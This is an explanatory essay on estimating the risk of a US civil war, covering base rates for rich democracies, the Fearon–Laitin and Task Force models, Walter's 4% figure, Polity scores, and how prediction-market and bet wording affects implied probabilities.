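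The Basque conflict is easier to classify, because no major list counts it as a civil war. *Armed Conflicts 1946–2001* lists it as a minor conflict in 1980–81, 1987 and 1991–92, and Fearon and Laitin left it out because too few people died. With a 25-death threshold, however, it counts as one onset, or as three if every return to violence is a new onset. Spain was also hardly a long-established democracy at the time, as it had held its first free election since the 1930s in 1977.

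The Uppsala and PRIO researchers classify the fighting in Greece from 1946 to 1949 as a war, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Major Episodes of Political Violence, 1946-2019* puts the dead at 150,000. But Greece was poor and had just emerged from German occupation, so most people would exclude it from a group of rich, settled democracies.

People tend to forget the case of France. *Armed Conflicts 1946–2001* records a war in 1961 and 1962 between the French government and the OAS, a secret army of settlers and officers who wanted to keep Algeria French. France was clearly a rich democracy. But most of the killing was in Algeria, so a forecaster who excludes colonial wars would presumably exclude this one too.

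The class has no civil wars in 2,000 country-years if we count only wars on home territory with 1,000 deaths in a year. Fearon and Laitin's threshold adds Northern Ireland, for a rate of 0.05% a year, and including Greece doubles that to 0.1%. A threshold of 25 deaths gives four conflicts (Northern Ireland, the Basque conflict, the OAS and al-Qaida), or 0.2% a year. Coding also matters in much larger samples. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl reran several published studies with their own list of civil wars for 1945 to 2016 and found that several important results about the causes or consequences of civil war depended heavily on how wars were coded.

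### Estimating from no wars or one

Dividing zero wars by 2,000 country-years gives a rate of zero, which implies that a civil war in a rich democracy is impossible. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a more believable rate from so few events. In the formulas, k is the number of wars and n is the number of country-years.

The oldest comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in effect added two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without it:

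rate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no wars in 2,000 country-years this gives 1 ÷ 2,002, or 0.05%. Laplace's formula follows from Bayes' rule if, before seeing any data, one thinks every annual rate between 0% and 100% equally likely. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, preferred a different starting assumption, which works out as half an imaginary year of each kind:

rate = (k + ½) ÷ (n + 1)

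This gives 0.025%. With a large reference class, the two estimates differ by at most a factor of two, and the gap narrows once the class contains wars.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the war rate instead of a best guess. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wars in n country-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After 2,000 country-years without a war, a forecaster can be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15% a year. By the same reasoning, the limit is about 4.7 ÷ n after one war and about 6.3 ÷ n after two.

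Laplace's starting assumption is strange for this subject, because it treats an annual risk of 90% as no less plausible than one of 1%. The worldwide record provides a better starting point. A forecaster can blend the narrow class with the broad one by treating the worldwide rate as though it were some number of extra country-years, m:

blended rate = (k + m × worldwide rate) ÷ (n + m)

A large m keeps the estimate close to the worldwide 1.93%, while a small m makes it depend mostly on the rich democracies' own record. The more similar countries' risks are, the better the worldwide rate predicts any one country's risk, and the larger m should be.

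Fearon and Laitin's August 2002 draft allows a rough estimate of m. Its 122 wars took place in 73 of 161 countries. If every country had run the same risk, chance would have spread that many wars over about 86 countries, so the risks must have differed. Fitting a standard model of unequal risks (a gamma distribution) to these numbers gives an m of about 75 country-years. This estimate is crude because it ignores that some countries were much younger than others, but it shows that the worldwide rate deserves far less weight than 2,000 country-years of direct evidence. It also makes Laplace's rule look better than its starting assumption. The rule adds one imaginary war, which is what 52 country-years at the worldwide rate would produce, and 52 is fairly close to 75.

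For a class of 2,000 country-years, the methods give these annual rates:

| Wars counted | Simple rate | Jeffreys | Laplace | Blend, m = 75 | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Northern Ireland | 0.05% | 0.075% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Northern Ireland and Greece | 0.10% | 0.125% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.31% |

Counting Northern Ireland raises the simple rate above zero, but it raises the blended rate only from 0.07% to 0.12%. The argument over its coding therefore matters much less than the choice between the narrow class and the whole world. A trader who starts from the worldwide rate of 1.93% needs the year's evidence to have a likelihood ratio between four and five to justify a price of 8 cents, while one who starts from 0.12% needs a ratio of about 70.

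### Whether the narrow class is rigged

People may choose rich democracies as the comparison because they already know the answer will be comforting. With enough conditions, anyone can build a class that contains no civil wars. Applied Divinity Studies warned against this, using the example of the claim that no Western democracy has had a civil war since the First World War. Spain is a counterexample, since the Spanish Republic had an elected government when war began in 1936. Starting the count in 1945 would exclude Spain, as would counting only long-established democracies, but these conditions look suspicious if they were chosen after the fact.

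One defence is to require statistical justification for each restriction. A University of Kent blog post discusses a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to choose between reference classes with Akaike's information criterion. The criterion favours models that fit the data well but applies a two-point penalty for each extra number they have to estimate. Dividing the world into "the West" and everywhere else requires estimating one extra rate, so the division is justified only if it improves the fit by more than two points.

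Fearon and Laitin's draft has 109 civil wars outside the colonies, two of them in the West. At the worldwide rate, about twenty Western countries observed for 55 years would have had around 18. If that rate applied to the West, there would be only about a three-in-a-million chance of seeing two or fewer. Separating the West from other countries improves the fit by roughly 26 points of deviance. Even if someone had tried hundreds of ways of dividing the world before finding this one, the result would still be hard to attribute to luck.

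The low rate of civil war in rich Western countries since 1945 is real, but it may not last. Campbell's examples, rivers and rainfall, change slowly, while countries can change quickly. The American republic was 72 years old and rich by the standards of the time when its civil war began in 1861. Any reference class that begins in 1945 leaves out that war, the only civil war the United States has had.

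The countries in the class also owe their peace partly to the same conditions. Most belonged to the American alliance system, and they shared a long economic boom and a common enemy. If those conditions explain the record, the 2,000 country-years are not 2,000 separate tests, because a change in the conditions could raise the risk in all the countries at once. One rough remedy is to count each country-year as a fraction of one. Using a quarter, and counting Northern Ireland as a quarter of a war, gives a blended rate of about 0.3% a year, more than double the earlier figure but still about a sixth of the worldwide rate. The fraction is a judgement, and a forecaster who believes that the past 80 years are almost no guide to the next year would choose a smaller one and get a rate closer to the worldwide 1.93%.

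It also matters which feature of these countries kept them peaceful. Fearon and Laitin found that democracies were no safer than dictatorships with similar incomes, so in their account the protection comes from a rich and capable state. On that view, a decline in American democracy would not by itself move the United States out of the safe group, though a collapse in the government's finances or policing might. The political scientist Barbara Walter disagrees, and compares the United States with partial democracies whose politics has split along identity lines.

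## Statistical risk models and the four per cent figure

Barbara Walter's best-known estimate is that countries have a 4% chance of civil war each year if they are only partly democratic and their politics has split into identity-based factions. That is more than thirty times the 0.12% a year that the record of rich democracies suggests. A price of 8 cents is perhaps two or three times too high if the United States now belongs in Walter's group, and more than sixty times too high if it still belongs with the rich democracies. The 4% comes from research that uses models to estimate risk from a country's traits, so judging it requires some idea of how those models work.

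### How a model turns traits into a risk

Most statistical studies of civil war use logistic regression. Researchers take a panel of country-years and add columns for traits such as income and population. A computer then finds the weights that best fit the record:

odds of a war starting = e^(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a trait, each b is its weight, and a sets the general level. Because the terms add in the exponent, a given change in one trait multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the other traits are. In Fearon and Laitin's August 2002 draft, for example, having $1,000 less income per person goes with 45% higher odds of a civil war starting in any given year.

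The draft also converts several effects into the chance of a war over ten years, holding a country's other traits at the median.

| Trait | Safer country | Riskier country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in 1985 dollars | under 1% at $9,466 | 17.7% at $579 |
| Population | 6.0% at 1.4 million | 14.7% at 56.3 million |
| Mountainous land | 6.0% with none | 12.4% with about half |
| Fuel as a share of export revenue | 9.2% if below a third | 19.1% if a third or more |

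The odds also varied with political conditions. They were 5.4 times higher in a country's first two years of independence and 70% higher if its regime had changed sharply in the previous three years. They were 81% higher in an anocracy (a government between full democracy and full autocracy) than in a full autocracy.

Fearon and Laitin explain most of these results, such as the lower risk of civil war in rich countries, by how easily a few hundred rebels can survive against a much stronger government. Mountains and large populations help rebels hide. Ethnic diversity, income inequality and discrimination against minority languages or religions had no clear effect once the model included income, though the inequality data were poor and covered only 108 countries. Fearon and Laitin argue that resentment is too common to predict where a war will start.

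Income alone would put the American risk under 1% a decade, or less than 0.1% a year. This is close to the rate for rich democracies, as expected, because both figures are based on largely the same wars. The country's huge population raises the estimate, but by less than its income lowers it. The United States is richer and more populous than nearly all the countries in the data, so the model is extrapolating on both traits.

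### The Task Force model

The US government set up the Political Instability Task Force in 1994, with CIA funding, to find early signs of serious trouble abroad. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the task force's best-known model, which covers countries with more than 500,000 people from 1955 to 2003.

They defined civil war much as Fearon and Laitin did, but they also forecast genocides and "adverse regime changes", meaning the collapse of a state, a radical revolution or a sharp move away from democracy. Of their 141 episodes of instability, 44 were regime changes alone, 25 were wars alone, one was a mass killing of political opponents, and 71 combined several types. France is on the list for 1958, when its Fourth Republic fell, and Greece for 1967, when the colonels seized power. The conflict in Northern Ireland is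 the only war listed in a rich, long-established democracy.

Episodes began in 1.9% of country-years, the same rate Fearon and Laitin found for civil wars alone. The rates match only because the Task Force added regime changes, which raised its count, and merged events that overlapped or followed closely on one another, which lowered it.

Because there were so few onsets to study, the team borrowed a method that medical researchers use for rare diseases. They matched each of the 117 onsets that had usable data with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable around that time. For an African country that fell into crisis in 1969, they picked three African countries that were stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four as they were in 1967, two years before the crisis. They repeated this with three separate random sets of stable countries and got nearly the same results each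 time.

The final model has four variables: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries have major internal conflicts, and whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority. Dozens of other candidates, including income and ethnic diversity, added nothing useful. The table shows how much each of the four multiplies the odds, with each regime type compared with a full autocracy.

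| Trait | Any instability | Civil war |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 28.5 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (not significant) | 1.7 (not significant) |
| High rather than low infant mortality | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Four or more neighbours in conflict | 22.0 | 16.7 |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 | 3.2 |

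A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections but falls short of full democracy in some other way. Factionalism means that rival blocs compete for control of the state to benefit their own members and do not compromise. Goldstone and colleagues gave Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup as examples. The effect on civil war is very large but very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 118.

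Using Fearon and Laitin's variables on the same cases, the team identified 69% of coming civil wars, compared with 81% using the Task Force's own. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that political institutions matter more than economic conditions. Their matching probably contributed to that conclusion, because comparing African countries only with other African countries removes most of the gap between rich and poor regions. Much of income's predictive power comes from that gap, which is also the main reason for thinking the United States safe.

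### What 80% accuracy means

The team flagged every country that scored above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off so that the model was about equally accurate for countries heading into crisis and countries staying stable. For civil wars, it correctly classified about 80% of onsets and about 80% of stable cases. But a flagged country's chance of war is much lower than 80%.

In 1,000 country-years with a base rate of 2%, a war begins in 20, and the model flags 16 of them (80%). It also wrongly flags 196 of the other 980 (20%). A war therefore begins in only 16 of the 212 flagged country-years, or 7.5%. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%). Among the 788 country-years that the model does not flag, the risk is 0.5%.

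Results on real data were very similar. Goldstone and colleagues ranked the world's countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using a model fitted only to earlier data. The riskiest fifth included 18 of the period's 21 onsets of instability, but it contained 251 country-years, so only 7.2% of them were followed by instability two years later. In the other four-fifths, the figure was 0.3%. The test slightly favoured the model, because the team had chosen its four variables after studying data that included 17 of the 21 onsets. Of the four onsets the team added later, the model put three in the riskiest fifth.

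Some of the 233 false alarms were probably followed by an onset in a later year. The team estimated that nearly half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Half in five years is about 13% a year, close to the 11% of top-tenth country-years that had an onset in the 1995–2004 test.

Two other figures from this research are easy to misread. In the matched samples, instability followed 87% of the country-years in the top tenth, but the team had built those samples so that a quarter of all cases were onsets, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the real world. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. The model was right 81% of the time in the 1995–2004 test, but predicting stability for every country every year would have been right 98% of the time and missed every onset.

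A forecast can score well without any skill if it includes wars already under way. Repeating the Heidelberg institute's list of wars for 2024 as a forecast for 2025 would have caught 82% of that year's wars but none of the new ones. The Task Force avoided this problem by leaving out countries with ongoing instability. Any claim that a system predicts conflict well needs to be checked for whether it counts ongoing wars, because a question such as Polymarket's is entirely about a new war.

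The team tried neural networks, expecting them to pick up interactions that a simple model would miss, but found no substantial improvement. Onsets seem to be too rare and too varied for more complicated methods to do much better.

### Where the 4% comes from

Walter joined the Task Force as an academic expert. In a 2022 talk to journalists, summarised in the National Press Foundation's *In A 21st-Century Civil War, Guerrilla Or Terrorist Attacks Are Directed At Civilians* (2022), she said that its analysts had examined 38 risk factors and found that anocracy and factionalism mattered most. A country with both has a 4% chance of civil war each year.

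She added that the risk "goes up by 4%" for every year the two features persist. This is only loosely true, and only of the cumulative risk. A steady 4% a year gives a chance of about a third over ten years, but the chance of war in the tenth year, if none has started by then, is still 4%.

The 4% figure does not appear in Goldstone and colleagues' article, but their results allow a rough check. The 7.2% risk for flagged countries covers every kind of instability, and 65 of the 117 onsets the team analysed began with a civil war. If the flagged cases had the same mix, about 4.0% of them saw a civil war begin. The match may be a coincidence, because the flagged countries are the riskiest fifth, which is not the same group as anocracies with factions. Still, the estimate suggests that 4% is a reasonable rate for high-risk countries between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

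Most of those countries were very unlike the United States. The 21 onsets from 1995 to 2004 were in places such as Nepal, Haiti, Niger, Albania and Yemen, and none was in a rich, long-established democracy. Walter said in the same talk that the Task Force did not study the United States. She applied the 4% to it because she saw the two features emerging there from 2016. But in 2022 she thought that the prosecutions after the attack on the Capitol had helped, and that the country was "not moving closer to civil war at this point". David Betz of King's College London has since used the 4% as a starting point for his own estimates of the odds of civil war in Western countries.

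### The American score

Whether the United States belongs in the group depends on its score in Polity, a data series from the Center for Systemic Peace that rates governments from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Scores of +6 and above count as democracy, and −5 to +5 as anocracy. The center's *United States* lists each change in the American score and the coders' reasons for it.

| From | Score | The coders' main reason |
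|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | +10 | Nixon's resignation ended a factional period |
| 8 November 2016 | +8 | Trump's election made politics factional |
| 22 March 2019 | +7 | The president stopped cooperating with congressional oversight |
| 5 February 2020 | +6 | Trump purged officials he considered disloyal |
| 3 November 2020 | +5 | Trump refused to accept the election result |
| 20 January 2021 | +8 | Biden returned to normal legal limits |
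| 20 January 2025 | 0 | Trump began ruling by decree |

The United States was therefore an anocracy for eleven weeks in 2020–21. The Center had moved it back out of that category by January 2022, when Walter's book on civil war came out. Walter mentioned the change in an article excerpted in History News Network's *The Threat of the US Becoming an "Anocracy" Again?*, and noted that the new score only equalled Brazil's in 2018. At that point the United States did not meet her first condition. By the Center's coding, it has met both since January 2025.

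The Task Force model is based on how a country chooses its leader and how its groups compete, rather than on its overall score. According to the Center, the factional code alone therefore put the United States at high risk from 2016, when its overall score was still high, at +8.

Other organisations rate American democracy much higher. The Pew Research Center reports that Freedom House still classed the country as "free" in 2025, although its rating had fallen further since 2005 than that of any other free country except Nauru and Bulgaria. The Economist Intelligence Unit gave it 7.65 out of 10, making it a "flawed democracy". V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, reports a steep decline, mostly in limits on presidential power. But the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented* explains that V-Dem reassesses elections only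 in years when a country holds them, so its election indicators for the United States had not changed in 2025.

Polity's zero is thus the harshest of these ratings, and it is hard to check against the Center's treatment of other countries. The Center lost its government funding in 2020, and its published scores for the rest of the world stop at 2018, so a forecaster who uses the zero is comparing a 2025 American score with much older scores for other countries.

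The Center also records the change in January 2025 as an adverse regime change, because the score fell by eight points and the threshold is six. If its coders are right, the United States has already had one of the events that the Task Force model forecasts, without a civil war. That would be a success for the model but rather weak evidence for a war.

### Violence inside the measure

Studies of regime type and civil war often find an upside-down U, in which full democracies and full autocracies have few wars and the governments in between have many. *Democracy and civil war* (Piccone, 2017) reviews this research and describes the evidence of risk for the middle group as significant but less conclusive than the evidence that strong democracies are safe. This is partly because governments in the middle also tend to be weak, so it is hard to tell whether regime type or weakness matters.

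The political scientist James Vreeland raised a more basic problem in *The effect of political regime on civil war* (2008). Polity's coders placed a country in the factional category when its politics was "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", and their guidelines said that extreme factionalism might show itself in civil war. Factional countries end up in the middle of the scale, so the finding that the middle of the scale predicts civil war may partly reflect violence already counted in the scale. When Vreeland removed the components that included the factional category, the link between anocracy and civil war disappeared.

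Fearon and Laitin had already noted that coders might lower a democracy's score because of early, low-level fighting, in which case some of the effect of anocracy would really reflect the early stages of a civil war. The effect also shrank and narrowly lost statistical significance when they changed how they treated years in which a government had collapsed.

Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and political violence to their model. If the factional code were only a stand-in for unrest, its effect should have shrunk. The effect barely changed, and they concluded that the danger came from polarised politics combined with half-democratic institutions. This is a good answer to the claim that the code measures only violence, but it is less convincing if coders noticed kinds of violence that the added measures missed, or if they knew what happened next.

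Hindsight is hard to rule out in the dating of factional periods. The Center dates America's first from May 1854, a little over six years before the southern states began to secede, and whoever chose that date knew about the Civil War. *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (Marshall and Cole 2023) reports that nearly two-thirds of factional periods since 1955 led to instability, but its definition of a factional period includes years when central authority had collapsed, which is itself a form of instability. Marshall works at the Center and co-wrote the Task Force article, so the people who built the model overlap with those who assign its most important code.

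A measure that partly reflects existing violence can still help forecast civil war. But someone who raises the estimate because American politics is factional, and raises it again for a riot or an assassination, may be counting the same kind of evidence twice. Unusually, the coders changed the American code in 2016 because of an election and the polarisation around it, without citing any violence, so it may be a weaker warning sign than the same code was in other countries.

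### From the class to the country

Marshall and Cole describe ten factional periods in "advanced or long-standing" democracies. Civil war followed in India, Israel and Sri Lanka, and adverse regime change in Cyprus, France, the Solomon Islands and Venezuela. The United States, Belgium and the United Kingdom had experienced neither by the end of 2021. Factional periods last about eight years on average, so ten would cover roughly 80 country-years. Three wars in that time is a rate of nearly 4% a year, again close to Walter's figure. But India and Sri Lanka were poor, and Israel's war was an uprising that began in the occupied Palestinian territories, so this rate may not apply to the richest democracies.

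The alternative is to start from the rich democracies' 0.12% and apply each model's effect for the change in American politics.

| Method | Multiplies the odds by | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 0.12% |
| Fearon and Laitin: an anocracy with recent regime change | about 3 | 0.4% |
| Task Force: a flag, with 80% accuracy | 4 | 0.5% |
| Task Force: from full democracy to factional partial democracy | 9 to 16 | 1.1% to 1.9% |
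| Walter: the rate for the whole group | not applicable | 4% |

The fourth row is a range because the Task Force's estimate is sensitive to which cases are included. The ratio between the two regime types is about 16 in the team's main results for civil war, but 9 when they reran the model with twelve fewer cases. All the adjusted figures also depend on the Center's coding being right.

The true risk is probably towards the lower end of the table. The models assume that factionalism multiplies the risk by the same amount in rich and poor countries, but there are hardly any rich factional democracies to test that on. If competent police and a solvent government are what stop political hatred turning into organised fighting, as Fearon and Laitin would argue, the multiplier should be smaller where both exist. The 0.12% also already includes some factional years, among them America's from 1967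 to 1974, so multiplying it by the full effect overstates the risk. *When should we be worried about civil war?*, Waging Nonviolence's review of Walter's book, gives the best reason for a higher estimate. Walter argues that war is likelier when one faction shares a race, religion, class and region, and that American parties have been dividing along those lines. The Task Force's yes-or-no code for factionalism cannot reflect such differences.

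Applying the Task Force multiplier to the 0.3% base rate would give 3% to 5%, but it would count American factionalism twice. The 0.3% comes from distrusting the post-war record because the conditions behind it might have changed, and factionalism is one of those changes.

The years since 2016 provide only weak evidence about whether the annual risk is 4% or 0.4%. The United States has been factional on Polity's coding for ten years without a civil war. The chance of that would be 66% if the risk were 4% a year and 96% if it were 0.4%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favour of the lower figure.

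## Fitting an annual rate to a question's dates and wording

Estimates of the annual risk of civil war in the United States run from about 0.12%, if the country still resembles other rich democracies, to 4%, if it belongs in Walter's group. Neither figure can be compared directly with the Polymarket contract's price of 8 cents, because the contract had 294 days left at that price and its definition of civil war matches none of those used in the scholars' lists. A forecaster has to convert the annual rate to the question's dates and then adjust it for the question's wording.

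### From an annual rate to a deadline

The compounding that hydrologists use for floods works for any annual rate r and any window of T years. The chance of T peaceful years in a row is (1 − r)^T, and the chance that a war starts before the deadline is what remains:

chance over T years = 1 − (1 − r)^T

T can be a fraction, so one month is 1/12.

| Annual rate | One month | One year | Five years | Ten years |
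|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 4% | 0.34% | 4% | 18.5% | 33.5% |

Multiplying a low annual rate by the number of years gives almost the same answer as compounding it. At 4% a year over ten years, multiplying gives 40%, which is too high because it counts a decade with two outbreaks twice.

Over 294 days, an annual rate of 0.12% gives a 0.1% chance, and Walter's 4% gives a 3.2% chance. The formula can also convert a chance back to an annual rate. An 8% chance over 294 days is 9.8% a year, so a buyer at 8 cents needed to think the United States faced more than twice the risk of Walter's average country.

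If no war starts, the price should fall even when nobody changes their estimate of the annual risk, because less time remains for one to start. Someone who still estimated the risk at 9.8% a year should have valued a Yes share at about 2.6 cents at the start of October and 0.9 cents at the start of December. The price of Manifold's 500-casualty question instead rose from 7% to 13% as its deadline approached. When one trader asked why others had pushed it up so much, another replied that the purchase had cost 100 units of play money, "basically nothing".

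A constant rate is a poor assumption when the danger is concentrated in part of the window. Fan, Sun and Zhao's *Whether Is Not When* (2026) studied 338 sets of Polymarket contracts, each set covering one question with several deadlines. One set was about when the United States would strike Iran. On 21 February 2026, a week before the strike, Yes cost 20 cents for a strike by 28 February, 63 cents by 31 March and 75 cents by 31 December. A constant rate that gave a 75% chance by 31 December would have given only 3% by the first date and 15% by the second. Traders evidently thought that a strike, if it came, would probably come soon.

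One of the benchmarks that Fan and colleagues used allows for this. It is the Weibull distribution, a standard formula for waiting times:

chance by time t = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets how long the event usually takes, and k sets how the danger changes over time. When k is 1, the danger is constant and the formula is equivalent to the earlier one. The danger falls over time when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1.

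Too few civil wars have begun in countries like the United States to estimate k, so a constant rate is a sensible default. The main exception is when risk is concentrated around a known date. If a year carries a 1% risk and half of it falls in the eleven weeks between a presidential election and the inauguration, the probability for a one-month question inside those weeks should be about 0.2%, more than twice the figure in the table.

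The period in which a war can start and still count may also be shorter than the question's stated window. If a question requires 1,000 deaths by 31 December, a war that starts at Christmas will count only if the killing is extraordinarily fast. If the fighting would take three months to reach the threshold, a war must start in the first 204 days of a 294-day question, which lowers the probability of Yes by about 30%.

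### What each question requires

Each added condition lowers the probability of Yes, or at best leaves it unchanged:

chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B, given A

When a question requires two conditions, the effect of the second depends on how likely it is once the first has been met. Requiring the government to recognise a civil war might cut the probability by only a tenth, because recognition would be quite likely if 1,000 people had already died fighting the army. If a question instead offers a second way to resolve Yes, that can only raise the probability.

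Polymarket's rule requires only a "wide consensus" of reporting. Its question about Britain, reproduced in Struct's *UK civil war in 2024*, required only "a consensus". Because the rule sets no death toll, a brief split in the army could resolve Yes if journalists agreed to call it a civil war. But most reporters called the conflict in Northern Ireland "the Troubles", and a similar one in America would probably resolve No. For this wording, the annual rate for rich democracies that leaves out Northern Ireland (0.07%) is a better starting point than the one that includes it (0.12%).

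Metaculus' *Will the USA enter a second civil war before 2031?* (2021) has narrower rules than its title suggests. It resolves Yes only if the president invokes the Insurrection Act, a law that allows the use of troops inside the country, and if, while the act is in force, fighting between residents and the military or National Guard, or among those forces, kills at least 500 people within six months. If private militias fought a war with each other, the question would resolve No regardless of the death toll, unless troops joined the fighting. It could resolve Yes if a crackdown killed 500 armed rioters, although few people would call that a civil war.

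Manifold's 500-casualty question has a low threshold because injuries count, but it also sets many other conditions. Clashes must occur in at least three states or territories, and one side must declare that it aims to overthrow the government, force several states to secede or otherwise break up the national government. The government must recognise an internal conflict or invoke martial law, and either the government or three major news agencies must call it a civil war. The rules also conflict on timing, because one clause requires only that the conflict begin before 2027, while another requires that it meet every condition by then.

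Manifold's *US civil war before 2028 with Charlie Kirk shooting as major cause?* refers to the conservative activist shot dead in September 2025. It requires 1,000 battle-related deaths in any twelve months, whereas Uppsala uses a calendar year. At least two sources from a fixed list, such as the International Crisis Group or RAND, must also describe the shooting as a major trigger. The market stood at 3%. If one war in four would lead two such sources to do so in time, that implies a 12% chance of war by the end of 2027, so 3% is not low.

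Manifold's *Will There be a Civil War or Violent Revolution in USA* originally had loose rules and would have resolved Yes if the army mobilised against domestic terrorism. One trader asked whether sending soldiers after a school shooter would count. The creator agreed that this was not the spirit of the question and changed the rules to require at least a month of conflict and 1,000 confirmed deaths. Another trader then objected that if one side bombed several cities, a war might end in days and the question would resolve No despite enormous losses.

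A Yes share should have been worth far more under the original rule than under the new one. The page for Metaculus' *Will there be major civil unrest or rioting in America before 2031?* (2023), which also lists related questions, shows that forecasters expected six large metropolitan areas to see unusual deployments of the military or federalised National Guard before the November 2026 midterms. Deployments like those might have resolved the market to Yes under its original rule. But the price was 21% before the change and 18% after, which suggests that many traders were going by the market's title rather than its rules.

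### How much of the spread is wording

The table converts each price to a yearly rate, assuming constant danger. The rates are approximate because the readings come from different dates.

| Question | What Yes requires | Price or forecast | Implied annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, before 2027 | 500 dead or injured, three states, declared aims, official and public recognition | 13% | about 15% |
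| Polymarket, before 2027 | Wide consensus that a literal civil war exists | 8% | about 10% |
| Manifold, by 2030 (revised rules) | 1,000 deaths and at least a month of conflict | 18% | about 4% |
| Manifold, before 2028 | 1,000 battle deaths, with the Kirk shooting named as a trigger | 3% | about 1.5% |
| Metaculus, before 2031 | Insurrection Act invoked and 500 deaths in six months | 3% | about 0.7% |

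The highest rate is about twenty times the lowest, and differences in wording can explain only a little of that gap. If three people are injured for every one killed, Manifold's 500 casualties means about 125 deaths, a quarter of the 500 that Metaculus requires. In Sambanis's data, dividing the death threshold by forty doubled the rate of new conflicts, so dividing it by four might raise the rate by a quarter. Manifold's other conditions lower the probability. The Insurrection Act condition probably lowers the Metaculus probability only slightly, because a president facing an armed rebellion would almost certainly invoke the act.

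Manifold's prices are also inconsistent. At a steady rate, a 13% chance over less than eleven months would mean roughly a 50% chance by the end of 2030, but traders put the chance by then at 18%, under rules that are not much stricter. Most of the spread must come from who is forecasting and what they have at stake.

Wording matters much more when it changes the kind of event. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of major unrest or rioting before 2031 at 75%, which is 25 times their 3% estimate for civil war with the same deadline.

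Very low forecasts can also be misleading when converted to annual rates. In Metaculus' *Will the USA enter a second civil war before July 2021?* (2020), the community forecast was 1% when the question closed, with less than three months to run. That is an annual rate of over 4%, about six times the rate implied by the 2031 question. Forecasters probably did not think the risk was that high. Metaculus accepted no forecast below 1% at the time, so people who thought the chance was 0.1% had to enter 1%.

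### Private bets as exercises in wording

Bettors have to agree on terms, and the odds they accept show what they believe. In 2018 the economist David Henderson bet against Stephen Davies of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, on whether the United States would have a civil war. Under the terms Henderson published on the economics blog Econlib (2018), he pays $400 if 1,000 or more people die in what appears to be a civil war in any 365-day period between June 2018 and June 2028. Otherwise, Davies pays $20.

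Davies had first refused odds of 10 to 1, which break even if the chance of war is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. At 20 to 1 the break-even chance is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. If Davies was looking for a fair bet, he put the ten-year chance somewhere between those figures, or 0.5% to 1% a year. Metaculus's implied rate falls inside that range. By December 2026, with eighteen months left and no war, a forecast of 4.8% for the decade should have fallen to about 0.7%, assuming a constant annual rate.

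Davies defined civil war as "widespread and serious violence of a political nature", which excludes gang wars but includes confused fighting like that in Somalia. Unlike the scholars' definitions, this one does not require the government to be fighting. Readers raised cases it leaves open. One asked about a single bombing that killed 1,000 people, and another about Americans carrying out something like the September 11 attacks. A third imagined left-wing and right-wing groups killing more than 1,000 people in a year of reprisals that never became more than a feud. Henderson was inclined to count this third case as a loss. Davies and Henderson agreed on the economist Bryan Caplan as arbiter because he had had trouble getting an opponent to pay.

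Caplan's own bet covers many countries at once. Caplan (2016) takes the other person's money now and repays eleven times as much if any European country that was not Communist in 1988 has a civil war with at least 10,000 deaths by the end of 2045. According to Econlib (2015), two people accepted, for $10 and $100. They break even if the chance of such a war is again 9.1%, or higher if they count thirty years of lost interest. One reader refused because a dollar now was worth more than ten dollars in thirty years, which is true for anyone who can earn 8% a year.

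About twenty countries over thirty years make 600 country-years, so at 0.07% a year the chance of at least one civil war is about a third. Half of the civil wars on Sambanis's list killed 19,000 people or more, so about a fifth is a better guess for a war of the size in Caplan's bet. Even that is probably too high, because the 0.07% comes almost entirely from the worldwide record. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 86.4% chance, leaving 13.6% for a war. The bet is less one-sided than it looks, mainly because it covers so many countries for so long.

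Because the bet requires 10,000 deaths, a change in political language alone cannot decide it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President Hollande declared that France was at war. Caplan replied on Econlib, "I bet on numbers – not rhetoric – for a reason." But the terms still include the words "civil war", and one reader dreaded reaching 10,000 deaths and then arguing over whether the war was civil. Another of Caplan's bets, described in *I Win My French Terrorism Bet*, avoided that problem. It covered all deaths in France from riots and terrorism over ten years, with a limit of 500, so nobody had to decide whether the violence was a civil war.

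### When a question resolves against its spirit

Precise terms can still produce a result that feels wrong. In 2007 Caplan challenged the writer Mark Steyn, who had predicted the collapse of the European Union, to bet on whether any large member would "officially withdraw" before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 and left on 31 January 2020. Econlib's *I Win My EU Bet* (2020) recounts that friends advised Caplan to concede after the referendum, but he refused and won by 30 days. A reader called it a draw in spirit. Steyn's original prediction was far from coming true, since the Union had not collapsed, but the bet was about the withdrawal of a single large member, which was much more likely.

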